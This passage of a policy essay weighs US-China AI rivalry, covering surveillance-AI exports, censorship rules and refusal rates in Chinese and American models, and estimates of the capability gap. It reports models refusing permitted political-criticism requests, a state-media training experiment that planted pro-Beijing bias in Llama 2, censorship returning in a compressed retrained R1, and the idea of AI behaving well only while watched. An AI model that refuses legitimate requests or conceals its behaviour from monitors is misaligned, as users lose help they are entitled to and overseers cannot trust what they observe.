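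They also found that a firm that won its first police contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and many were for commercial customers. The economists think access to government data, such as video from street cameras, partly explains this. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. The Chinese state's demand for control seems to have encouraged innovation in this industry, although dictatorships often hold innovation back because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build. This makes it harder to assume that repression will slow China down.

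### Sales to other governments

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (first issued in 2023, revised 2025), the same four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215, but their customers differed, as shown by the average number of deals per buying country among the world's 100 largest economies.

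| Buyers | Deals with Chinese sellers | Deals with American sellers |
|---|---|---|
| **Mature democracies** | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| **Autocracies and weak democracies** | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Some of this difference arises because mature democracies tend to be richer and buy more technology of every kind. The economists therefore compared Chinese and American sales of surveillance AI with each country's sales of other advanced products, such as robots and genetic equipment. China sells most of those other products to democracies and autocracies about equally. Relative to the pattern for those products, an autocracy or weak democracy was 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from China. The equivalent figure for the United States was close to zero.

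A figure of zero means that American companies sold surveillance AI to autocracies about as readily as other advanced technology, not that they held back. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had published policies restricting such sales. IBM's depended on the type of government, Microsoft's covered police departments, and Google's covered all governments. The Chinese pattern also appears in sales made before 2018, when the first of these restrictions began, so American restraint doesn't explain it. Chinese foreign aid doesn't explain it either. The remaining explanations are that Chinese products suit the needs of autocrats or that Beijing quietly subsidises the sales, and the data are not enough to separate the two.

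Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. The estimate is barely statistically significant, but no similar pattern appears among mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

The most worrying result, and the least secure, is that autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw a greater decline in the fairness of their elections. Only one in 21 of the heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five in 23 of the lighter ones. But when Beraja and colleagues ran the same test on purchases from the United States, the decline was at least as large on average, though much less certain. They therefore don't claim that the technology caused the decline. They think a government that is tightening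 its control may do several things at once, including buying surveillance AI, buying weapons and weakening elections.

If that is right, the main question is whether such a government could have bought the same thing elsewhere. Keeping Chinese companies out of a country would protect its citizens only if the replacement were worse at the job, more expensive or subject to conditions on its use. The American result suggests that some governments in this position already had another supplier. Comparing similar governments that could and could not buy from China would settle the matter, but nobody has yet done so. The figures also stop in 2021, before language models became widespread.

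### Whether technology changes its buyers

CNAS (2023) told Congress in May 2023 that at least 80 countries had adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, and described this as the spread of China's "model of digital authoritarianism". The word "model" implies that buyers also adopt China's way of governing. Mueller and Yoo (2023), in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, dispute a version of this claim about the internet.

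In 2019, the Chinese company Huawei proposed New IP, a set of technical rules for moving data across networks, to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The *Financial Times* reported that New IP would include a "shut up command" for cutting off communications, and critics saw it as a way of building authoritarian control into the internet. Several governments objected, and the proposal failed.

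Mueller and Yoo doubt that control was the aim, because China already had control over the existing internet. It licenses internet companies, routes foreign traffic through state-run gateways, holds companies responsible for what their users post, and makes users register under their real names. The agency also decides by consensus and cannot force anyone to adopt a standard, so it is a poor way to impose one on the world. Mueller and Yoo find it equally plausible that Huawei wanted to sell equipment to factories and other industrial customers, which fitted Beijing's economic plans.

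In ChinAI, Ding's objection to Anthropic drew on the broader point that the internet "failed to liberate China, Russia, and Iran". In this view, laws and institutions determine how a government uses its technology.

The export figures partly support them. Mature democracies also bought Chinese surveillance AI, and their elections did not deteriorate as a result. But facial recognition differs from a network protocol, which carries every kind of traffic, because police buy it to find particular people. Evidence from Chinese prefectures suggests that it helps them suppress protest. The countries most at risk are probably weak democracies, where leaders may be tempted to repress their opponents but still face some resistance. Beraja and colleagues group these countries with outright autocracies, so their results don't show whether Chinese technology has helped turn any weak democracy into an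 autocracy.

Mueller and Yoo accept that China's ideal internet might be repressive, and they say engineers should oppose any design likely to restrict civil liberties. But they object to assuming that every Chinese standards proposal is a plot, since it may simply be a commercial product.

### The duty to uphold "core socialist values"

China requires its language models to serve political ends. Under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, providers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) must uphold "core socialist values". The rules ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In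 2024, 238 services completed this process.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how the regulator enforces the rules. Inspectors test whether models give suitable answers to politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had improved their blocking of sensitive and pornographic material.

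Pan and Xu also put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. They asked each question 100 times and used both Chinese and English for all but one model. Many of the questions were about subjects that China is known to suppress, including events that censors had removed from social media and the topics of Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

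Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false or misleading. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and praised the government for creating "a clean space". DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was only about 8 percent, so false answers were much less consistent across Chinese models than refusals were.

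A Chinese model might refuse to answer because of the law, or because decades of censorship have removed the relevant facts from the Chinese text it learned from. If the text were the whole explanation, asking in English should remove most of the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu found that language mattered, but much less than where the developer was based. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models, was released before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also came from a university, which may explain why it was less restrictive.

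Pan and Xu note that this evidence doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals, but the case that it did is strong, because the regulator itself has described making companies tighten their filters. The exact refusal rates are harder to generalize from. They come from questions chosen for their sensitivity, so a model that refuses a third of them may refuse almost nothing in everyday use. Three of the four Chinese models also date from 2023.

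*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which compares answers about political figures, found that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot popular in China, showed no such pattern. Some of the answers counted as refusals came from models that had no information about the person, which is another reason refusal rates can mislead.

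### Chinese censorship in American models

American models pick up some of this material too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes a *Nature* study that found Chinese state media in a public collection of text that developers use for training. The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen little or none of this material, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave the more pro-Beijing answer nearly 80 percent of the time. After training on 64,000 such items, it described China as a democracy, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy.

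This is better evidence of cause than a survey of finished products, because the researchers changed the training and observed what happened. They could not do this with private models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 84 percent of the time, and Claude Opus's was 88 percent of the time. These differences could also come from independent Chinese writers with different views, but the Llama experiment shows that state media alone could produce them.

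Models also refuse requests in ways that match foreign censorship. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. The board sent its requests from Australia, where Chinese and Thai speech laws don't apply. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China and Thailand, compared with 14 percent for five freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write any of five protest flyers about Xi but wrote all five about Trump. In the Thai and Cambodian cases, the reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Pro usually mentioned local criminal penalties, such as those for insulting the king.

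This result is a reason not to take for granted that American models will carry freer values, as Anthropic does in its case for a democratic lead. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so an American company can remove this kind of censorship if it chooses. No law stops it, whereas a Chinese company would break the law by doing the same. Osmonbekov also notes that neither investigation showed Beijing deliberately manipulating the American models.

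Chinese censorship in language models may affect Chinese speakers outside China the most. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a program that could tell censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy, and found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it covered. It warns that information control meant for people in China now reaches Chinese communities abroad.

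### What survives when foreigners download a model

How much censorship comes with a downloaded DeepSeek model depends on where the company put it.

Some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese, using the company's online service in February and March 2025. For some topics, the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". A filter of this kind runs on the company's computers, so it does not affect people who run the model's weights on their own machines.

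Censorship trained into a model is harder to escape because it remains when people run the model themselves. *R1dacted* (2025) studies this censorship in R1. It collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that DeepSeek used in making R1. V3 censored only about 13 percent of them. Selecting prompts that R1 censored exaggerates the difference, but a gap this large suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship in R1's later training. Both models came out after the 2023 rules, so the law doesn't determine how much a developer censors.

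R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that R1 skipped this step in 96 percent of its refusals. When the researchers made it skip the step on 100 harmless requests, it refused only three. The missing reasoning is a useful sign of censorship but probably not its cause, so forcing the model to reason would not necessarily produce an answer.

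Retraining largely removed R1's refusals to discuss subjects that China censors. Perplexity released the retrained model, R1 1776, to its customers in February 2025. The company had experts identify about 300 censored subjects and built a training set of some 40,000 prompts in several languages. This took a tiny fraction of the work of training R1 originally.

But the old behaviour could return. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* tested a smaller R1 1776 model and found that a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, refused requests about Chinese politics, sensitive historical events and censorship, while the uncompressed version did not. A likely explanation is that retraining had changed many weights only slightly, and rounding them undid some of the changes. People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware, so their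 copies may not behave as the original release did in tests.

The model's original training data also limits what retraining can recover. If a developer only trained the model not to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, further training can bring out information about the event from the original data. But if the developer removed the event from that data, whoever retrains the model has to add the facts back. The Chinese regulator is pressing companies to clean up their data sources, which could make such removals more common.

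A political slant is harder to find than a refusal, because the model still gives a fluent answer. Perplexity worked from a list of topics China was already known to censor, which would miss a bias in how a model describes, say, a trade dispute or a foreign election. The Llama experiment shows how little training it takes to introduce such a bias. Open weights let a foreign company correct the political bias in a Chinese model, but they also let a foreign government add its own censorship to an American open-weight model as easily as to a Chinese one.

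## Would a China-led world be less free?

Chinese surveillance and censorship today mostly restrict people in China, and the foreign governments that use Chinese surveillance tools mostly chose to buy them. Anthropic and others who want an American lead fear that if China came out ahead, people elsewhere would lose freedom too. Whether they would depends on what China led in. It might have the strongest models, or be the main supplier, with most of the world's companies and governments relying on Chinese AI. It might be the main rule-maker, shaping the technical standards and international agreements that govern AI. Or it might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all its rivals.

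One country need not have all of these at once. American companies have the strongest models, but Xi Jinping has announced a plan to make China the world's top AI provider, according to The Spillover, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes three routes by which a leading country's values might spread. The country might pull so far ahead that others follow it ("breakaway tech dominance"), its products might carry its values ("encoded values"), or it might shape the international rules ("emergent control regimes"). Drexel works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and wants the United States to compete harder with China. But he thinks American policymakers are preoccupied with dominance, which he considers unlikely, and neglect the other two routes.

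### The strongest models

If China had the best models but little power over other countries' markets or rules, the Chinese state would gain better tools for its police, censors, hackers and armed forces. People in China would probably lose the most freedom, along with Chinese emigrants the state monitors abroad. Other countries would face more capable hacking, the danger Anthropic saw in a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. China could also use military superiority to take away people's freedom directly, above all in Taiwan, a democracy that Beijing claims as its own territory.

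Other countries would not necessarily adopt China's politics if China led in AI. People who expect them to do so often point to Britain, whose language, law and institutions spread across the world after it industrialised first. But Britain spread them largely by conquest and settlement, so the comparison applies only if a lead in AI allows something similar.

Drexel doubts that either country will get so far ahead, because Chinese developers trail American ones by only months. He adds that even many optimistic researchers have become sceptical of a "takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself faster than people could. He points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which many of the bomb's developers had expected to last, ended after four years. His point about takeoff is the weakest, given how much AI already helps to build its successors.

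### The main supplier

The idea of encoded values is that designers build their priorities into what they make. Drexel's example is the Roman aqueduct, which supplied public fountains first, then public baths, then private homes. AI can carry values more directly, because a developer can train a model to express certain views or avoid certain subjects, as Chinese law requires. Drexel thinks the most likely bad outcome is that cheap authoritarian AI spreads across the world by outselling slightly better American products. Chinese "smart city" systems, which combine city services with surveillance, are already spreading in poorer countries.

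His other main example, the internet, points the other way. American engineers designed it to be open and hard to control from the centre, yet China turned it into a powerful instrument of surveillance and censorship. Drexel concludes that technology doesn't preserve its makers' values unless someone works to protect them. But the same should be true of Chinese technology. A free country with capable engineers should be able to remove the censorship from a Chinese model, as Perplexity largely did with DeepSeek's R1. Countries without such engineers are more exposed to the censorship, and governments that like it will keep it.

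According to Democracy Digest, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that plenty of leaders are happy to copy China's methods, so China is not forcing its model on an unwilling world. In Dartmouth's *Smart Authoritarianism* (2025), the political scientist Jennifer Lind calls China the world's leading provider of technologies of repression. She attributes this to the government's need to control 1.4 billion people, which gave the industry a huge customer at home.

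A dominant supplier could also put pressure on its customers. If a country's hospitals and ministries relied on models running in Chinese data centres, Beijing could read the data they sent or threaten to cut off their access. It would have much less of this power over a country that downloaded the models and ran them itself. Washington would have similar power over countries that relied on American suppliers, so a buyer has reason to want several suppliers whatever it thinks of either government.

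### What Beijing wants

How China would use such power depends on what its leaders want. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism and foreign policy, examines Xi's talk of offering other countries a "China solution" in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019). She argues that the Communist Party acts abroad mainly to keep itself in power at home, which she called a "defensive effort" in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In her view, the Party wants a world in which its own rule is secure, and needs other countries to become dictatorships only so far as that helps.

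Stanford APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy* describes a later version of Weiss's argument, in which the Party's goals of sovereignty, security and development compete. China is therefore uncompromising about Taiwan but flexible on matters less important to its survival, such as United Nations peacekeeping. In *Making the world safe for autocracy*, an interview with The China Project, Weiss also warned that people may exaggerate China's part in the worldwide retreat from democracy and overlook causes within each country.

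*China's Threat to Global Democracy*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that every country's foreign policy tries to make the world safe for its own way of life. It says analysts readily accept that ideology drives American foreign policy but have been curiously reluctant to accept the same about China. The Miller Center's *The Irony of China* adds that the Chinese Communist Party has reason to want a different world, because the international order, largely designed by the United States, put pressure on China to become a democracy. The Party is now trying to redesign that order, it says.

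Weiss and her critics largely agree that the Party wants to stay in power, but disagree about what that requires. If the Party mainly fears foreign criticism and foreign support for its opponents, it may be satisfied when other countries keep quiet about Taiwan, Xinjiang and its own record. But if it sees the existence of successful democracies as a threat because they show Chinese people an alternative, it has a motive to weaken democracy everywhere.

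The censorship in DeepSeek and Qwen fits the narrower aim better, because it is heaviest on questions about China's own politicians. But this evidence comes from a time when China was not the dominant supplier, and a government's aims can expand as it gains power.

American policy could also affect which aim the Party pursues. If the Party expects the pressure from foreign intelligence services that Amodei favours, it has more reason to treat democracy abroad as a danger. If Weiss is right, the United States could make the contest less zero-sum by not challenging the Party's rule within China, though many people who care about freedom there would consider that a large sacrifice.

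### The main rule-maker

Drexel bases his case for taking rules seriously on the Cold War. In 1945 hardly anyone expected the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on nuclear controls, yet they later supported a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on testing and an international inspection agency. They did so out of self-interest while continuing to compete. The country that proposed the rules could also benefit from them. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech in 1953 improved America's image and pushed the Soviet Union into building reactors for other countries at great expense.

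Drexel thinks the United States is better placed than China to lead in making AI rules because it has more allies and more experience. It has already led one declaration on the responsible military use of AI. But he complains that American experts spend much of their effort on idealistic proposals that neither government would accept.

China would probably affect freedom less by writing international rules than by supplying technology. International standards seldom force a government to spy on its citizens, and other countries can reject a proposal, as they did with Huawei's New IP. The greater danger is that rules and institutions would stop protecting people from their own governments. A dictator's opponents suffer when nobody outside the country records what happens to them. According to a 2026 report by the American organisation Freedom House, quoted by Democracy Without Borders, a growing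 number of authoritarian governments are working together to undermine civil society groups, international institutions and election monitoring.

Some rules would have little effect on freedom no matter who wrote them. An agreement to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons would be just as useful if a Chinese diplomat had drafted it, as long as it didn't also give governments new powers over political speech.

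### World dominance

The answer changes if one country could overrule all the others, because then nobody could choose another supplier or reject a standard. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., April 2025) drew 87 comments on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety.

In the highest-rated answer, Erich Grunewald said that the values built into the system were only part of the problem. An AGI project under Chinese control would probably be more secretive, so the world would be less likely to hear about near-disasters and reckless decisions. He cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. The United States also has voters, courts, a free press and independent organisations, which might improve regulation or stop someone from using an early AGI to seize power. The Party's control over China is not total, but far fewer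 people there could stop it.

Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, thought China had a much smaller community working on the dangers of very advanced AI. Mitchell Porter answered with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China. The report counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models and identified 11 main research groups. These counts don't measure how much influence the researchers have over companies or the government.

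The commenter sanyer thought, like Katzke and Futerman, that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overturn American democracy from the inside. If so, asking whether the United States or China should have a decisive strategic advantage amounts to asking which small group should rule.

This is a good reason to doubt that a democracy would stay democratic after gaining such power, but courts, journalists and legislators can still act before then. They can expose a secret project, refuse it money or insist that several institutions share control. These checks might fail, but they give the United States a better chance than China of avoiding rule by a single faction. That is reason enough to prefer an American project if one of the two is unavoidable, but a much weaker reason to want either country to build one.

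It is also hard to predict how the Party would rule if nobody could remove it. It polices speech partly because it fears losing power, so a completely secure Party might let people say more and intervene only against violence. But dictatorships have rarely loosened their control just because they felt safe, and free speech is worth much less if it can never change anything.

The greater loss might come over centuries. People have changed their minds about slavery, the rights of women and the treatment of minorities, often after long arguments that rulers disliked. If one party controlled the world permanently, it could stop such arguments, and its mistakes might never be corrected. Taiwan shares much of its cultural heritage with China and became a democracy, which is a good reason to attribute this danger to the political system rather than to Chinese culture. An American faction with the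 same power could do the same damage.

### Would the Party stop a dangerous AI sooner?

The Party's obsession with power might even be useful to people who fear losing control of AI more than they fear China. In a May 2025 podcast interview with Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, the political scientist Victor Shih described a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, then the senior official in charge of AI policy. In Shih's account, Ding wanted China to invest in AI but not to go all out until it knew where the brakes were. Shih says the Party fears that someone inside or outside the country will use AI to take away its power. He expects it to place people in government agencies and companies who can stop a system in an emergency. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has someone who can shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet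 company has a team that can do this.

China might stop a system that was escaping human control sooner than the United States would. The Party would see such a system as a rival and could act without first overcoming a company's objections in court. China also seems willing to put other goals ahead of speed. Its courts have protected workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and Beijing was still turning away Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 after Washington had approved their sale. But refusing the chips also protects Chinese chipmakers from competition, so it may be weak evidence of caution.

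The obvious objection is Chernobyl, where a secretive government that punished people for bringing bad news failed to prevent the worst nuclear accident in history. An engineer at a Chinese AI company might see a warning sign and keep quiet for fear of being labelled a troublemaker. One who did report it could only tell superiors in private and hope they acted, whereas an American engineer could also go to the newspapers or Congress.

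Shih's own account of the Party supports this objection. He said that it often chooses bad policies to protect its power, even when better ones wouldn't threaten its survival, and that nobody dares to contradict Xi in meetings. When Patel asked what would make officials shut down an AI system, Shih gave the example of AI spreading material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors could remove it. Staff trained to spot forbidden pictures may be of little use against a system that behaves well while it is being watched.

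China may therefore be better than the United States at stopping an AI project once its leaders decide to, but worse at informing them that they should. Warnings can reach the public more easily in the United States, but the government must still be willing to act on them. Even if China could stop dangerous projects in time, that would protect people from AI that escaped human control but not from the Party, which would still control China's AI.

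### How free is the United States?

Much of the case for an American lead assumes that American institutions would restrain how the government used it. Two organisations that rate political freedom reported in 2026 that those institutions had weakened. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results from V-Dem, which is based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden and compiles ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (Freedom House, 2026) summarises Freedom House's scores for political rights and civil liberties. Both sets of scores cover 2025.

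| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **V-Dem: liberal democracy (0 to 1)** | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| **V-Dem: rank among 179 countries** | 51st | 171st |
| **V-Dem: electoral democracy (0 to 1)** | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| **V-Dem: checks on government and civil liberties (0 to 1)** | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| **Freedom House: overall freedom (0 to 100)** | 81 | 9 |

The United States fell from 20th to 51st in V-Dem's democracy ranking in one year, and for the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy. Its score dropped by 24 percent, the largest one-year fall in V-Dem's US data, which go back to 1789. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline as large as the US decline since 2023 took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in both India and Turkey.

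The worst damage was to Congress's ability to restrain the president. V-Dem's score for this fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while its score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. This matters for AI because if Congress rarely investigates the executive, it is less likely to find out how an intelligence agency is using a powerful model.

Freedom House found a milder decline. It took three points off the American score, the joint largest fall among free countries, which brought the score to its lowest level since the scale began in 2002. The score had fallen by 12 points over two decades, under presidents of both parties. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still gives the United States 32 points out of 40 for political rights and 49 out of 60 for civil liberties.

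The organisations differ partly because V-Dem's main index gives more weight to checks on the executive, where the damage was concentrated. Both rely on expert judgement, and experts who dislike a president may give lower scores. But the fall in V-Dem's score is more than three times the standard deviation it reports for the American score, so ordinary disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain it. V-Dem rates elections only in years when a country holds them, so its 2025 figures rely on the 2024 election, which it considered free and fair. V-Dem will rate the November 2026 midterms in its next edition.

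Even after this decline, the United States (0.57) is closer to Denmark (0.88), which tops V-Dem's ranking, than to China (0.04). The two governments still differ greatly in how they treat their own citizens. But the scores measure only freedom at home, and a government that respects its own voters can still support a friendly dictator or spy on foreigners, who cannot vote against it. The gap is therefore at best indirect evidence of how each government would treat people outside both countries.

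### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested American checks on the use of AI. In July 2025 Anthropic had signed a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The company wanted to keep safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor.

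The Pentagon could reasonably have argued that a country might want its elected government, rather than companies like Anthropic, to decide how its army fights, and it could have bought its AI elsewhere. Instead, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which Urwin (2026) calls an unprecedented step against an American company.

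Anthropic sued, and on 26 March 2026 the federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. On 27 August she ruled that the designation was unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which didn't suggest a real fear of sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

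Lin's ruling didn't settle the matter. In a parallel case, a federal appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions while the lawsuit continued, according to MeriTalk. On 3 September, a week after the ruling, the Pentagon official Emil Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

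The dispute gives some support to each side of the argument about American freedom. Anthropic publicly refused the military, took the government to court and won, which would be very hard to imagine in China. But the government punished the company first, and kept treating it as a risk after losing. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from retaliation but doesn't protect Americans from surveillance. MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon doesn't have to keep using Anthropic's technology, and by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems. If another company accepts the terms that Anthropic refused, only Congress or a different lawsuit can limit what the Pentagon does with that company's models.

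The dispute presents Anthropic as a defender of civil liberties, so the company has an interest in how people see it. But it is still awkward for Anthropic's position on foreign policy, because the company wants the United States to have the most powerful AI by a wide margin, and the government that would benefit tried to punish the company for asking for limits on domestic surveillance.

### The view from other countries

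People outside the two countries don't clearly prefer American leadership. Gallup has found that more people around the world disapprove of each country than approve of it. These ratings don't measure views on AI, and someone who dislikes both governments might still trust one much more than the other with a powerful technology. But the ratings are evidence against assuming that the rest of the world would welcome an American lead as a victory for its own freedom.

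Some of the answers to Tomás B. express the same doubt. One non-American commenter agreed that Americans would be better off if the United States won, but couldn't see a good outcome for everyone else under either Trump or Xi. This commenter expected both governments to take control of any very powerful AI, and thought the best argument for the American side was that someone more ethical might replace Trump within four years. Another commenter was uneasy about Americans who believe they know what is good for other people.

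### What holds under any American government

An American lead in AI could easily outlast the president in office when it is won. Even people who trust the current administration therefore have reason to want legal limits on domestic surveillance and shared control over the most powerful systems before the United States gets far ahead, because they have to consider what later administrations might do. People who distrust the current administration also have reason to want these protections by then, since they can't assume that a later one will undo the damage.

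Weaker checks on power in the United States also reduce how much risk is worth taking to beat China. Suppose one of the two countries will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the chance of permanent rule by one faction is 90 percent if China gains it and 30 percent if the United States does. If racing makes an American win 20 percentage points more likely, it cuts the chance of permanent one-faction rule by 12 points, a fifth of the 60-point difference. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 12 points to the risk of an equally bad disaster, such as losing control of AI. If American institutions weaken enough to raise the 30 percent to 60, the benefit falls to 6 points, and so does the added risk that would cancel it.

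The relationship doesn't depend on these illustrative numbers. To justify an all-out race to superintelligence, Americans need to believe both that their own institutions would hold and that racing adds little danger. They need to believe much less to justify keeping surveillance tools away from repressive governments. That policy protects people whether the tools come from China or the United States, and it works only if American companies have to follow it too.

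## How far behind Chinese models are, and how they keep up

In early December 2026, the best Chinese model open to the public was about three months behind the best American one on general tests. In hacking, the gap was roughly four to seven months. Anthropic proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months, at least four times the general gap, so the United States would have to build a lead it does not have now.

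### How to measure a gap in months

Researchers measure the gap by taking the follower's best score and finding when the leader first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On 3 December the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, the highest score of any open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

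The measured lag depends on the day it is measured and on which release date is used. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. But Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting from then, the lag was 52 days. The later date is the relevant one for someone who wants to run a private copy. A comparison of what two countries can build should use the date each developer first had the model, which outsiders rarely know.

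Raschka compares open models with closed ones. Comparing Chinese models with American ones gives a similar answer, because Chinese companies release the weights of their best models and the leading American companies don't. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of general ability. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of subjects. Two other estimates cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch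 AI's data on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| | Model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI, April 2026** | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| **AISI, July 2026** | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| **Barry, October 2026** | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| **Epoch AI, average for 2026** | Best open-weight models | General | 4 |
| **Raschka, December 2026** | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |

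Estimates of the gap differ partly because they measure different things. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and users of the website Arena, who compare models' answers, ranked it above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. By Raschka's measure of general ability, K3 was 95 days behind.

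A low hacking score can also be deliberate. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). When a developer does this, the lag overstates how far behind its knowledge is. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the weakened model matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, a lag of about four months, counting to Kimi's launch in October.

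The estimated lag also depends on which American model is treated as the Chinese model's equal. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models*, DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 5 months behind if matched with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but 8 to 9 months behind if matched with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

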